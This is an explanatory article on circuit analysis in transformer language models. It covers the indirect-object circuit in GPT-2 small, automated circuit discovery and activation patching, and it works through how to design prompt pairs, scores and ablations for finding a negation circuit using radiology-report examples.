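# Finding the smallest subnetwork behind one language behaviour: circuit analysis of negation in transformers

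## What a circuit is, and why negation is a good test

Circuit analysis is a method for finding how a neural network produces one behaviour. A researcher picks something narrow that a language model does, such as supplying the right name at the end of a sentence, and searches the model for the smallest set of parts that does it. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to reverse-engineer trained networks into steps a person can follow. Most of the work on language concerns the transformer, which *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) describes as the standard architecture for large language models.

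Many of these models still get negation wrong. In a radiology report, "There is no evidence of pneumonia" means that the radiologist looked for the disease and did not find it. A program that misses the "no" records the disease as present. Can researchers find the smallest subnetwork that handles negation, and would finding it help people who build or check clinical tools?

### From text to a score for the next token

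A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and scores how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. Most circuit work follows *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) in describing the steps in between. The model first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream at that token's position. The stream is a running total that every later part of the model reads from and adds to, and it does no processing of its own.

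The processing happens in layers, and each layer has two kinds of part. Attention heads move information from earlier token positions to the current one. For every position a head computes a set of weights over the positions up to that point, takes a weighted mix of what it reads there, and adds the result to the stream:

$$h(x)_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_V\, x_j$$

Here $x_j$ is the residual stream at position $j$, and $A_{ij}$ is the weight that position $i$ gives to position $j$. This weight depends on how well a "query" vector at position $i$ matches a "key" vector at position $j$. The matrix $W_V$ determines what information the head takes from each position, and $W_O$ determines how the head writes that information to the residual stream. Because the weights are computed separately from the information being moved, a researcher can intervene on either one alone.

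The heads are followed by the MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, a feed-forward network that transforms the information at each position separately. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), an overview of the field, notes that people often treat these blocks as the place where more abstract processing happens. MLP blocks have been harder to interpret than the heads, and Elhage and colleagues left them out of the toy models they analysed.

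After the last layer, a final matrix converts the stream at the last position into one number, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A higher logit means a more probable token, and the logit difference between two tokens determines how many times more probable one is than the other.

### The model as a graph

Each part adds its output to a shared total, so every later part can use that output, including parts many layers away. Researchers can therefore draw the model as a graph. The nodes are components, meaning any parts a researcher can intervene on, usually attention heads and MLP blocks. The edges are the connections from one component's output to another's input.

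GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019 and interpretability researchers still use for experiments, has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one MLP block. With the token input and the logits, that makes 158 nodes. Khadka (2026), in *MechRL*, counts roughly 32,000 edges between them, treating a head's query, key and value inputs separately. The more recent small models that Li and Subramani (2026) examined in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* have more components, from 234 in Gemma 2 2B to 1,188 in Qwen3 4B. Testing every subset is infeasible even for GPT-2 small, since its 144 heads alone have about 10<sup>43</sup> subsets.

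A circuit is a subgraph of components and edges that reproduces a chosen behaviour when the researcher ablates the rest of the model. Ablating a component means removing its contribution by setting it to zero, to an average, or to the value it takes on a different prompt. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) stress in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that this is an operational definition. The circuit a researcher finds depends on how they draw the graph, select the edges and measure success.

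Reproducing the behaviour is only one of the three tests for a circuit that *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) proposed. Faithfulness is how much of the full model's behaviour the circuit reproduces on its own. A circuit is complete if it contains every component that contributes to the behaviour, including backups, and minimal if no component can be removed without loss.

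Their toy example shows why faithfulness is not enough. Suppose a model has two identical mechanisms running in parallel, either of which can produce the answer alone. A circuit containing only one of them is perfectly faithful, but it is still a wrong account of the model, and disabling that circuit would not stop the behaviour.

### The circuit for indirect objects

Wang and colleagues devised these tests for their own circuit, which became the model for the method. Their task was indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the correct next token is "Mary". A simple way to find it is to list the names so far, cross out any that occurs twice, and give the one left.

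The team generated sentences of this kind from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 of them, GPT-2 small's logit for the right name was on average 3.56 higher than its logit for the wrong one, which makes the right name roughly 35 times as probable. The right name had the higher logit in 99.3% of sentences.

They worked backwards from the logits. For each attention head, they replaced its output on the real sentence with its output on a sentence containing three unrelated names, let the change reach the logits only directly, and recorded how far the logit difference moved. Three heads stood out, the *name mover heads*, which attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output. To check that these heads copy names in general, the team fed other names through their weights. The name was among the five top-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, against less than 20% for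 an average head. Two other heads lower the logit of whichever name they attend to. The team called them *negative name mover heads* and guessed that they make confident mistakes less likely.

The same replacement trick, applied to the name movers' queries, revealed four *S-inhibition heads* (S for "subject"). They attend to the second "John" and make the name movers attend less to both occurrences of that name, so that they attend to Mary instead. Earlier in the circuit, other heads detect that "John" is repeated. *Duplicate token heads* attend from the second "John" to the first. *Induction heads* detect the repetition by another route, using *previous token heads*, which copy information about each token to the position after it.

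The researchers then ablated all the name movers at once to check for anything they had missed. To their surprise, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads had compensated. The team added the eight strongest of these to the circuit as *backup name mover heads*.

The finished circuit has 26 heads in these seven classes, or 18% of the model's 144 heads. Wang and colleagues give its size as 1.1% because they count each head at each token position separately. With every other head ablated, the circuit kept 87% of the full model's logit difference. Each head in the circuit mattered, though for some the effect was as small as 1% of the original score.

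The circuit fell short on completeness. If it were complete, deleting the same heads from the circuit and from the full model should hurt both about equally. It passed this test when heads were deleted at random or a whole class at a time, but a search for the worst case found sets of heads whose removal made the two scores differ by up to 3.09, most of the original 3.56. The MLP blocks also stayed in place throughout, and the model cannot do the task when all of those after the first layer are removed. The circuit is therefore at best the smallest set of attention heads, and it relies on much else in the model that nobody had explained.

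The team made one small attempt to use what they had learned about the circuit. Because it relies on detecting the repeated name, they inserted a sentence about Mary before the final clause, so that her name was repeated too. GPT-2 small then gave the wrong name a higher probability 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence was about John, the rate was 0.4%. The team had correctly predicted a failure from the model's internals, although they conceded that someone could have found such sentences without knowing the circuit.

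### From hand work to automated search

Nearly every class of head in that study needed its own hypothesis and experiment, and few behaviours have had such attention since. Researchers moved to automating the search. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) introduced ACDC, an algorithm that runs the interventions systematically and prunes whatever the behaviour does not need. By July 2026, Seth, Gosalia and colleagues offered thirteen discovery algorithms in one software library, described in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026). Khadka trained a single program on twelve behaviours, and it prunes circuits for behaviours that were not in its training data. With all of these methods, a person still has to choose the behaviour and the graph, and then work out what the surviving components do, since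 the algorithms only list them.

Because of backup heads, a method that scores a circuit's parts one at a time can rank a backup above the part it backs up. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) returned to the IOI circuit and measured how much of the behaviour disappears when one group of heads takes its values from a counterfactual prompt, altered so that the right answer changes. The backups scored 0.74 and the name movers 0.14. This order is wrong because the backups compensate when the name movers are disturbed, which makes the name movers look dispensable. When the team also held components further downstream at their normal values, which prevented compensation, the name movers scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60.

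A search also yields only one circuit for a behaviour, and others may be just as good, so the "smallest subnetwork" may not be unique. Bayat Makou and colleagues ran ACDC repeatedly on a simple copying task and got circuits with different edges that, as far as their tests could show, carried out the same computation.

### Why negation is not a sum of word effects

Much factual recall in language models seems to work by addition. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) found several distinct mechanisms, each too weak to produce the answer alone, whose contributions add up to the right token. *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example prompt "The Colosseum is in the country of", where "Colosseum" and "country" each contribute independently to "Italy".

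The contrasting prompt is "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". The word "amphibian" favours tokens like "frog", but "not" can precede any concept, so it doesn't favour any particular token on its own.

A little arithmetic shows that no amount of adding will do. Suppose each word contributed a fixed amount to the logit difference between "frog" and "dog", where a positive total means "frog". Let "amphibian" contribute $a$, "mammal" $m$, "not" $n$, and the rest of the prompt $c$. The right answers then require:

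| Prompt | Right answer | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| An animal that is an amphibian is a | frog | $c + a > 0$ |
| An animal that is not an amphibian is a | dog | $c + a + n < 0$ |
| An animal that is a mammal is a | dog | $c + m < 0$ |
| An animal that is not a mammal is a | frog | $c + m + n > 0$ |

The two amphibian prompts force $n$ to be negative, and the two mammal prompts force it to be positive. No value satisfies both.

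The components' outputs still add up in the residual stream, but "not" and "amphibian" cannot contribute independently. Some component has to respond to the two in combination, and because the words sit at different positions, attention heads have to move at least some of the information between them. This makes negation an attractive test. A circuit proposed as an explanation of negation should include the place where information about the negating word and the negated word is combined, and a circuit without it is incomplete, however well it scores.

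An open-ended negated question also requires the model to find a different answer of the right kind. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) uses the example "What is not the capital of Spain?", to which a sensible reply is a city other than Madrid. Yoon and colleagues tested eight models on questions from six benchmarks, with and without a negating expression. When a model had answered the plain question correctly, it repeated that answer to the negated question in 37% to 71% of cases, depending on the model. Among the commercial models, the rate was about 40% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 52% for GPT-5.6 Luna. These figures show that adding "not" can leave a model's answer unchanged, but they should not be read as error rates for ordinary text, because few people have reason to ask such questions.

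Negation is a suitable test case because models respond to it, so there is a circuit to find. Zhou and colleagues gave six open models 648 pairs of prompts, each pair differing only in a negating word, and compared the logits of two candidate answers. The correct answer had the higher logit at least 91% of the time on the plain prompts, but only 45% to 58% of the time on the negated ones, which is close to chance. Yet the negating word shifted the logit difference in the right direction in at least 95% of pairs. The shift was often too small to reverse the models' preference because other influences inside them outweighed it.

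Linguists call the negating word the cue and the stretch of text it negates the scope. In "There is no evidence of pneumonia", the cue is "no" and the scope is "evidence of pneumonia". Removing "no" leaves a sentence that reports evidence of the disease. A language model that mishandles the cue can therefore reverse the finding, while many of its other errors are near misses, such as a wrong date or a neighbouring city. The reversed finding still reads like an ordinary diagnosis. A circuit for negation would identify the attention heads that carry information from "no" to "pneumonia". In principle, an engineer could then inspect those heads as well as the output.

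## Turning negation into prompt pairs and a score

To search for a negation circuit, an algorithm needs pairs of prompts and a score that changes when the model treats the two prompts in a pair differently. The algorithm returns the components that affect this score, so by choosing the prompts and the score, the researcher decides in advance much of what the circuit will explain.

The running example is a pair of prompts in the style of a radiology report:

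- Clean prompt: "There is no evidence of pneumonia. Pneumonia is"
- Counterfactual prompt: "There is clear evidence of pneumonia. Pneumonia is"

The two prompts differ in one word. The correct next word is "absent" after the clean prompt and "present" after the counterfactual. Each prompt needs the short second sentence because a model scores the next token, and neither answer could directly follow the first sentence.

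### The counterfactual defines the task

Researchers compare the prompts by activation patching, the method that revealed the name mover heads by swapping component outputs between runs. Replacing a value with an identical value does nothing, so the method detects only components that respond to the difference between the prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate this with "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between them finds components that process the person but misses those that make the answer a country, since both answers are countries. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, make the same point about ablation with values from other prompts, which deletes only the information that varies across the prompts.

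Three ways of altering the pneumonia sentence therefore give three different experiments:

| Counterfactual prompt | Right answer | What the comparison isolates |
|---|---|---|
| There is clear evidence of pneumonia. Pneumonia is | present | The effect of "no" as against an affirming word |
| There is evidence of pneumonia. Pneumonia is | present | The effect of "no", mixed with the effect of moving every later word one place |
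| There is no evidence of asthma. Asthma is | absent | Which disease the prompt names |

In the asthma version, both runs contain "no" and the answer to both is "absent", so the score barely changes and cannot be used to find negation.

Even the first version is imperfect, because chest reports also use "clear" to mean normal, as in "the lungs are clear", and some components may respond to that association. Rotating several affirming words ("clear", "new", "strong") would reduce the problem. Zhou and colleagues used the more neutral "indeed", as in "An animal that is indeed an amphibian is a".

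Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, point out that in indirect object identification, a counterfactual that replaces a name with a random one changes the model's task from producing the right name to choosing it over a random one. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) uses two counterfactuals for multiple-choice questions, one that swaps the letter of the correct option and one that swaps its content.

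How much the choice of contrasting prompts matters seems to depend on the behaviour. *CircuitSteer* (2026) kept its target prompts for Gemma 2 2B fixed and changed only the contrasting ones. For toxic text, contrasting with ordinary web pages gave a circuit that shared almost no edges with the original, yet steering the model with it had a similar effect. For sycophancy, tested with multiple-choice questions, the method failed completely when the contrasting text lacked that format. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) found that, in a protein model that detects repeated sequences, changing the counterfactual affected the circuit's size more than its mechanism. For negation, it seems safest to run at least two counterfactuals and compare the results. Heimersheim and Nanda advise narrow contrasts for exploring and a wide range of prompts for confirming a circuit.

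### Keeping the tokens lined up

Deleting "no" from one prompt shifts every later word one position earlier. If each word is one token, position 3 holds "no" in one prompt and "evidence" in the other, and position 4 holds "evidence" and "of". Many fast search methods subtract one prompt's activations from the other's, position by position. Seth and colleagues warn that unequal lengths add spurious signal to the scores, because components get credit for differences between unrelated words. They discard such pairs by default, or pad the shorter prompt with neutral tokens.

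Studies that have to insert a cue can match positions by role instead. Yoon and colleagues paired the words the two prompts share and ignored the inserted expression, though every word after it still sits one or more positions later than in the prompt without it.

Alignment also matters across pairs, because researchers usually average a component's effect over many examples. "Pneumonia" and "asthma" may take different numbers of tokens, so position 7 may fall on different parts of the sentence in different prompts. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) describes two remedies. Researchers can generate all examples from one fixed-length template, or they can define a few roles that recur in every example and average the effects for each role. For negation, useful roles would be the cue, the last token of the negated phrase and the last token of the prompt.

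The answers need the same care. A logit belongs to a single token, so the simplest design uses answers that are one token each in every model tested. Mueller and colleagues imposed this rule on the names in their sentences. For longer answers, Zhou and colleagues compared the first token at which the two answers diverge, while Yoon and colleagues added up the log-probabilities of all the tokens in each answer:

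$$s(a \mid x) = \sum_{k} \log P(a_k \mid x, a_{<k})$$

Here $a_k$ is the $k$-th token of answer $a$, and $a_{<k}$ are the tokens before it. The sum uses the whole answer, but longer answers tend to score lower because they have more factors below one.

A single pair of answer words can also mislead, since a component might make "absent" more likely without doing the same for "excluded" or "negative". For their patching experiments, Zhou and colleagues gave each prompt several right and wrong answers and compared the average logit of the right answers with that of the wrong ones.

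### Testing scope as well as the cue

The pneumonia pair has a weakness even when its prompts are aligned. In the amphibian and mammal prompts, the right answer depended on the negated word, but here "no" always goes with "absent" and "clear" always goes with "present". A model could pass just because "no" raises the logit of "absent", without connecting "no" to pneumonia.

Adding a second finding closes this loophole. An effusion is a build-up of fluid, in this case around the lung:

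| Report sentence | Question | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| There is no effusion but clear pneumonia. | Pneumonia is | present |
| There is clear effusion but no pneumonia. | Pneumonia is | absent |
| There is no effusion but clear pneumonia. | Effusion is | absent |
| There is clear effusion but no pneumonia. | Effusion is | present |

Both report sentences contain the same words, and changing the question reverses the answer. Adding a fixed contribution from each sentence to a fixed contribution from each question cannot produce all four correct answers, for the same reason that the sum failed on amphibians and mammals. The model has to determine which finding is in the scope of "no". Testing a circuit found on the simple pair against these four prompts would show whether its components track scope or only detect the negation cue.

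Double negation is another way to test the same thing. "It is not true that there is no evidence of pneumonia" should move the model towards "present", compared with "It is indeed true that there is no evidence of pneumonia". A component that pushes towards "absent" at every negating word will push towards the wrong answer here. Real reports also contain sentences such as "Pneumonia cannot be excluded", which has two negative expressions but means that the disease remains possible. Neither answer is right, so the sentence does not belong in a two-answer experiment.

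### Several cues, and whether to pool them

Clinicians negate in many ways, and each cue needs a counterfactual of its own:

| Cue | Clean sentence | Counterfactual sentence |
|---|---|---|
| not | Pneumonia is not seen. | Pneumonia is clearly seen. |
| never | The patient never had pneumonia. | The patient once had pneumonia. |
| denies | The patient denies chest pain. | The patient reports chest pain. |
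| without | The patient has a cough without fever. | The patient has a cough with fever. |

The cues differ in meaning. "Denies" records what a patient said, which may be untrue. "Never" describes the patient's history and doesn't establish what today's X-ray shows. Yoon and colleagues ran into this problem when they built negated questions with "not", "n't", "never" and "by no means". They had a language model check 126,756 pairs for grammar, ambiguity and scope, and dropped 17% of them. Most of the rejected pairs failed on scope, and 84% of those failures involved "never", because it added a meaning about time. People also find scope hard to judge. When three of the researchers checked a sample of 240 pairs by hand, all three agreed on scope for only 77%.

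Pooling all the negation cues into one search could hide differences in how the model processes them. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) show this problem with other tasks in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*. They searched Llama 3.1 8B for a circuit using an equal mix of arithmetic problems and questions about which object is in which box. The resulting circuit had a faithfulness of 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.70 on boxes, where 1 matches the full model. The circuit for arithmetic alone scored −0.17 on boxes, so the two tasks use different mechanisms, which the merged circuit's high scores had hidden. They then compared variants of a single task, such as active and passive versions of a sentence. Each variant's circuit worked on the other variant in only 43 of 136 pairs.

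Wording alone can have a similar effect. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, looked for the circuit behind subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, sentence by sentence, and found that the sentence templates fell into two groups whose circuits shared almost no edges. By contrast, *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) studied models that grade text and found that rewording the instructions changed the circuit about as much as drawing a new data sample did. Nobody can tell in advance which case negation resembles, so a careful study would search for a circuit separately for each cue and template, test each circuit on the other cues and templates, and pool only the circuits that transfer.

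The researcher also needs separate data for finding the circuit and for testing it. Splitting the pairs at random is not enough, because "There is no evidence of pneumonia" could end up in one set and "Pneumonia is not seen" in the other. Yoon and colleagues kept all the negated versions of a question in the same split. Mueller and colleagues used names and objects in their private test set that don't appear in the public data. The clinical equivalent is to hold out whole diseases, and preferably a template and a cue as well.

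### Four scores

Write $\ell_x(t)$ for the logit of token $t$ after prompt $x$. The logit difference in the running example is

$$\Delta(x) = \ell_x(\text{absent}) - \ell_x(\text{present})$$

The logit difference should be positive for the clean prompt $x$ and negative for the counterfactual prompt $x'$. Heimersheim and Nanda trust this score most. Because the residual stream is a sum, the components' contributions to the logit difference roughly add up. Probabilities don't add in this way, since raising a logit by 2 can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. The subtraction also cancels anything that raises both answers' logits equally, such as a component that promotes adjectives in general.

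A score built on one answer lacks this protection. *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2* (Al Mofael, Kuhn and colleagues, 2026) subtracted a single target word's log-probability after the negated sentence from its log-probability after the plain one, and counted a positive result as a failure. That is correct only if the target suits the negated sentence. If it suits the plain sentence, as "France" suits "Paris is the capital of", a model that handles "not" correctly should make the word less likely after negation, and the score would count this as a failure. Negation may also make the next word harder to predict, which would lower the probability of almost any target.

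Accuracy counts how often the right answer wins. Zhou and colleagues compute it separately for the two kinds of prompt, and add a measure of sensitivity, which asks only whether the cue moves the score the right way. Over $N$ pairs:

$$\text{Acc}_{\text{negated}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} \mathbb{1}[\Delta(x_i) > 0] \qquad \text{Acc}_{\text{plain}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} \mathbb{1}[\Delta(x'_i) < 0]$$

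$$\text{Sensitivity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} \mathbb{1}[\Delta(x_i) > \Delta(x'_i)]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Accuracy is easy to understand but a poor guide during a search, because many components each contribute a little and accuracy reflects only the one that changes the answer.

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence ignores the two chosen answers and compares the model's predictions over the whole vocabulary:

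$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_{t} P(t) \log \frac{P(t)}{Q(t)}$$

Here $P$ is the full model's distribution over next tokens and $Q$ is its distribution after an intervention. The KL divergence is zero only if the two are identical, so it exposes a circuit that scores well merely because it leaves out components that work against the right answer. But it also measures changes unrelated to negation, and Wu and colleagues ran into numerical problems with it.

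### Sensitive to negation and still wrong

Suppose the logit difference is −0.5 on the clean pneumonia prompt and −3.0 on the counterfactual. The cue has moved the score by 2.5 in the right direction, so the pair counts as sensitive. But the model still gives "present" the higher logit on both prompts, so on the clean one it reports a disease that the radiologist ruled out.

Splitting the score into two parts makes the situation plainer:

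$$b = \frac{\Delta(x) + \Delta(x')}{2} \qquad c = \frac{\Delta(x) - \Delta(x')}{2}$$

The clean score is then $b + c$ and the counterfactual score is $b - c$, where $b$ is the model's bias towards one answer regardless of the cue and $c$ is the effect of the cue. A pair is sensitive whenever $c$ is positive, but the model answers both prompts correctly only when $c$ is larger than $|b|$. In the example, $b$ is −1.75 and $c$ is 1.25, so the clean score is −0.5 and the model answers the clean prompt incorrectly.

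Patching between the two prompts explains $c$. It misses components that favour "present" equally in both runs, because swapping their outputs changes nothing. A researcher could therefore find the complete circuit for the effect of "no" and still not know why the model gets the answer wrong. Explaining the error takes a different experiment, such as ablating components on the negated prompt alone to see which ablations restore the right answer. Zhou and colleagues did this and traced errors to attention heads in the later layers. *Failure by Interference* (2025) similarly attributes mistakes in closing brackets to faulty mechanisms that outweigh sound ones.

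### Checking that the behaviour exists

All of this assumes that the model responds to negation. Rai and colleagues restrict circuit study to behaviours that a model reliably shows, and Mueller and colleagues also want good performance on the counterfactual prompts. On their benchmark, GPT-2 small completed 92% of the indirect-object sentences correctly but correctly answered only 6% of some simple multiple-choice questions about colours. A search would rank components for either task, but the ranking for the colour questions would mean very little.

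For the pneumonia pairs, the check requires running the model once per prompt, without interventions. The researcher records the logits and probabilities of both answers, then calculates the two accuracies and the sensitivity for each cue and template, because overall averages can hide large differences. Al Mofael and colleagues, using their own score, found failure rates from 25% to 100% across their eight templates. The researcher checks the plain prompts first, because if a model cannot answer "present" after "There is clear evidence of pneumonia", there is no baseline for "no" to change.

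Zhou and colleagues also tested whether the shift in logit difference could arise by chance. They replaced the two answers in every pair with arbitrary tokens, measured the average shift, and repeated this 500 times for each of six models. The average shift was larger with the real answers than with the arbitrary ones ($p < 0.002$ for every model).

Researchers often keep only the pairs on which the model succeeds. *Failure by Interference*, for instance, keeps a counterfactual only if the model's preference flips. This gives a stronger signal, but the resulting circuit describes only the successes, so a study should report how many pairs it dropped. On Zhou and colleagues' negated prompts, this rule would remove about half the data.

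### How the design fails

Most design faults show up in these measurements or in the first results of a search. One fault, a very small gap between the clean and counterfactual scores, is easy to mistake for a bad circuit. Faithfulness scores usually divide by this gap, so a pair with almost no gap can produce an enormous score. Wu and colleagues traced the most extreme scores for individual sentences to small gaps and found nothing wrong with the circuits. Seth and colleagues mark such scores as invalid.

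| Fault | How it shows in the data |
|---|---|
| The model ignores the cue | The logit difference is about the same on both prompts, and sensitivity is near 50% |
| The model leans heavily to one answer | One accuracy is near 100% and the other near zero |
| Neither answer suits the prompt | Both answers have tiny probabilities, and arbitrary tokens shift as much as the real answers |
| Both prompts in a pair have the same right answer | The gap is close to zero, and faithfulness is huge or has the wrong sign |
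| The tokens are out of line | Large effects at every position after the cue, which vanish when the prompts have equal length |
| The contrasting prompts differ in format | The search finds components that recognise the format, or none that affect the behaviour |
| The model notices the cue but not its scope | High accuracy with one finding in the report, about 50% with two |
| The data mix several mechanisms | The pooled circuit does well on every cue, but circuits found on one cue fail on others |
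| The search has fitted particular words | Faithfulness drops on diseases and templates held out of the search |
| An intervention damages the model in general | The logit difference improves only because the wrong answer's logit falls, and KL divergence is large |

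## Intervening on components and scoring a subnetwork

Running the pneumonia prompts through a model shows whether it responds to "no", but not which components are responsible. To find them, a researcher changes a component's output while the model runs and records the effect on the score, which is still the logit of "absent" minus the logit of "present". All the pneumonia scores below are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

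### The three runs of activation patching

1. **Clean run.** The researcher runs "There is no evidence of pneumonia. Pneumonia is" and saves the output of every component at every token position. The score is 4.0.
2. **Counterfactual run.** The researcher runs "There is clear evidence of pneumonia. Pneumonia is". The score is −3.0.
3. **Patched run.** The researcher runs the counterfactual prompt again, but overwrites one attention head's output with the output saved from the clean run. The model computes everything after that head as usual, from the altered residual stream. The score is now 0.5.

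The two prompts differ by 7.0, and restoring the head recovers 3.5 of that, or half the effect:

$$\frac{0.5 - (-3.0)}{4.0 - (-3.0)} = \frac{3.5}{7.0} = 0.5$$

The researcher repeats the third run for each of the other components. The resulting fractions need not add up to 1, because if one head passes its information to another, restoring either may recover the same half.

A result of 0.5 also needs checking. A patch that only destroyed the model's ability to choose between the two words would move the score from −3.0 to about 0, which counts as 43% of the effect. Heimersheim and Nanda warn of this false positive and advise examining the two answers separately to see whether the logit of "absent" has risen.

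### Restoring a value and inserting one

The patched run above restores a component's clean value in a counterfactual run, which tests whether the component is sufficient to bring the behaviour back. Inserting a counterfactual value into the clean run tests whether the component is necessary, since the score should fall if the model depends on it.

The two tests often give different results. For example, inserting the same head's counterfactual value might lower the score only from 4.0 to 3.0, a seventh of the effect. In that case, the head can restore half of the behaviour, but replacing its value has little effect, perhaps because another head carries the same information.

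Heimersheim and Nanda explain such disagreements with two small circuits in which components A and B both feed C. In the first, C needs both A and B. Restoring A alone has no effect because B still has its counterfactual value, but inserting a counterfactual value into either one breaks the behaviour. In the second, C needs only one of them, so restoring either one recovers the behaviour, but breaking only one has no effect. A search that uses only one kind of patch will miss components in one of these circuits.

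Negation can produce the first kind of circuit, depending on the prompts. Suppose the counterfactual changed both the cue and the disease, to "There is clear evidence of asthma. Pneumonia is". If one head carries the cue and another carries the disease, restoring only the cue head would leave the model with roughly "no evidence of asthma", which doesn't imply that pneumonia is absent. In the original pair, both prompts name the same disease, so restoring the cue head alone can restore the answer.

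A successful restoration can also identify one stage of a circuit but miss the earlier ones, because the restored component's clean output already includes their contribution. In Heimersheim and Nanda's toy circuit for completing "Nobel Peace" with "Prize", an early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron turns the combination into the answer. Restoring the neuron alone brings back "Prize", but restoring the head alone does not. Inserting counterfactual values shows that the model needs both.

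### Locating the effect in the sentence

Researchers can patch a head at every token position at once to test whether it matters, or at a single position to find where it matters. A head that matters at the first "pneumonia" may be moving information about the cue to the word it negates. One that matters at the final "is" may be retrieving the result for the answer.

Heimersheim and Nanda suggest starting more coarsely, by patching the whole residual stream at one layer and position. In the pneumonia pair, the positions before "no" are identical in both runs, so patching them changes nothing. Before the first layer, the runs differ only at the cue, and restoring the stream there recovers the full 4.0. After the last layer, only the stream at the final "is" feeds the prediction, so restoring it there also recovers 4.0. Somewhere in between, the effect moves from the cue to the end of the prompt,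 possibly by way of "pneumonia". The heads worth patching individually are those in the layers where it moves.

### Path patching

Patching a head changes the input of every later component that reads from it. Path patching limits the change to one route, from a sender to a receiver. The procedure that Wang and colleagues used on GPT-2 small goes as follows:

1. Run both prompts and save the heads' outputs.
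2. Run the clean prompt with the sender set to its counterfactual output and every other head held at its clean output. Save the value that the receiver computes from this.
3. Run the clean prompt once more, replace only the receiver's value with the saved one, and let the rest of the model run normally.

The change in the logit difference measures how much the model depends on that route. Holding the other heads fixed blocks any route that passes through them. Wang and colleagues let the MLP blocks recompute, so a "direct" route between two heads in their study may still run through an MLP block.

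*How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) applied the technique to prompts that give the year a war or other event began and leave the model to supply the year it ended. The counterfactual changes the starting year to one ending in "01". A component that normally favours years after 1812 will then favour years after 1801, so the model makes more mistakes. The researchers could test the connection between the eleventh attention layer and the eleventh MLP block by changing only what the block receives from that layer.

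For the pneumonia prompts, path patching could distinguish two arrangements that look the same under ordinary patching. Head A might pass the negation to head B, which then writes "absent", so that A affects the output only through B. Or A might write "absent" directly to the output, while B only strengthens or weakens the signal.

*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) extended the method to any set of routes, so a researcher can test a whole proposed circuit at once. But the number of complete routes from input to output grows exponentially with the number of layers, so most studies work with single edges or whole components.

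### What to put in a component's place

To score a circuit, a researcher ablates everything outside it, and there are several candidates for the replacement values.

| Ablation | Replacement value | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | A vector of zeros | A zero output means "no information" to the rest of the model |
| Mean | The component's average output over a set of prompts | The average is neutral with respect to the behaviour |
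| Counterfactual | Its output on the paired counterfactual prompt | The two prompts differ only in what the researcher is studying |
| Optimal | The constant that least disturbs the model's predictions | The least harmful constant best represents the component's absence |

Many papers use "resample ablation" to mean counterfactual ablation, while others use it to mean taking the value from a random prompt in the dataset.

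Setting a component's output to zero is the simplest intervention but the hardest to defend. If a head adds roughly the same vector on every prompt, later components may rely on that vector, and zeroing the head removes it. The model may then fail for reasons unrelated to negation.

Mean ablation removes only what varies across the chosen prompts, so its effect depends on which prompts are averaged. An average over negated reports alone would still contain the negation, and replacing a head's output with it could leave the behaviour intact. Averaging over equal numbers of "no" and "clear" prompts avoids this.

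Counterfactual ablation removes the information about "no" and also inserts information about "clear". Miller and colleagues show this effect in a circuit that recalls which of three sports an athlete plays. Mean-ablating the whole model gave about 33% accuracy, the same as guessing. Counterfactual ablation gave 0%, because the replacement values always came from an athlete in a different sport.

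Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate these two kinds of harm. They call the loss of information about the prompt *deletion*, and the insertion of misleading or inconsistent information *spoofing*. Only deletion shows what the component contributes. To reduce spoofing, they learn a replacement constant by gradient descent:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathcal{L}(M_A(x, a),\, M(x))\big]$$

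Here $M(x)$ is the full model's prediction on prompt $x$, $M_A(x, a)$ is its prediction when component $A$ outputs the constant $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far apart the two predictions are. No other replacement independent of the prompt can do less damage on average, so any extra damage from zero or mean ablation must be spoofing.

By this measure, there is a lot of spoofing. Li and Janson ablated GPT-2 small's attention heads and MLP blocks one at a time on the indirect-object task. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11% as much damage as zero ablation, 33% as much as mean ablation and 89% as much as counterfactual ablation. Optimal and counterfactual ablation also ranked the components similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.59 between zero and counterfactual ablation.

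There is a good case for using optimal ablation to measure how much a component matters, but it has a practical drawback: the best constants depend on which other components the researcher ablates. ACDC, the pruning algorithm, would therefore need new constants for each candidate circuit it tests.

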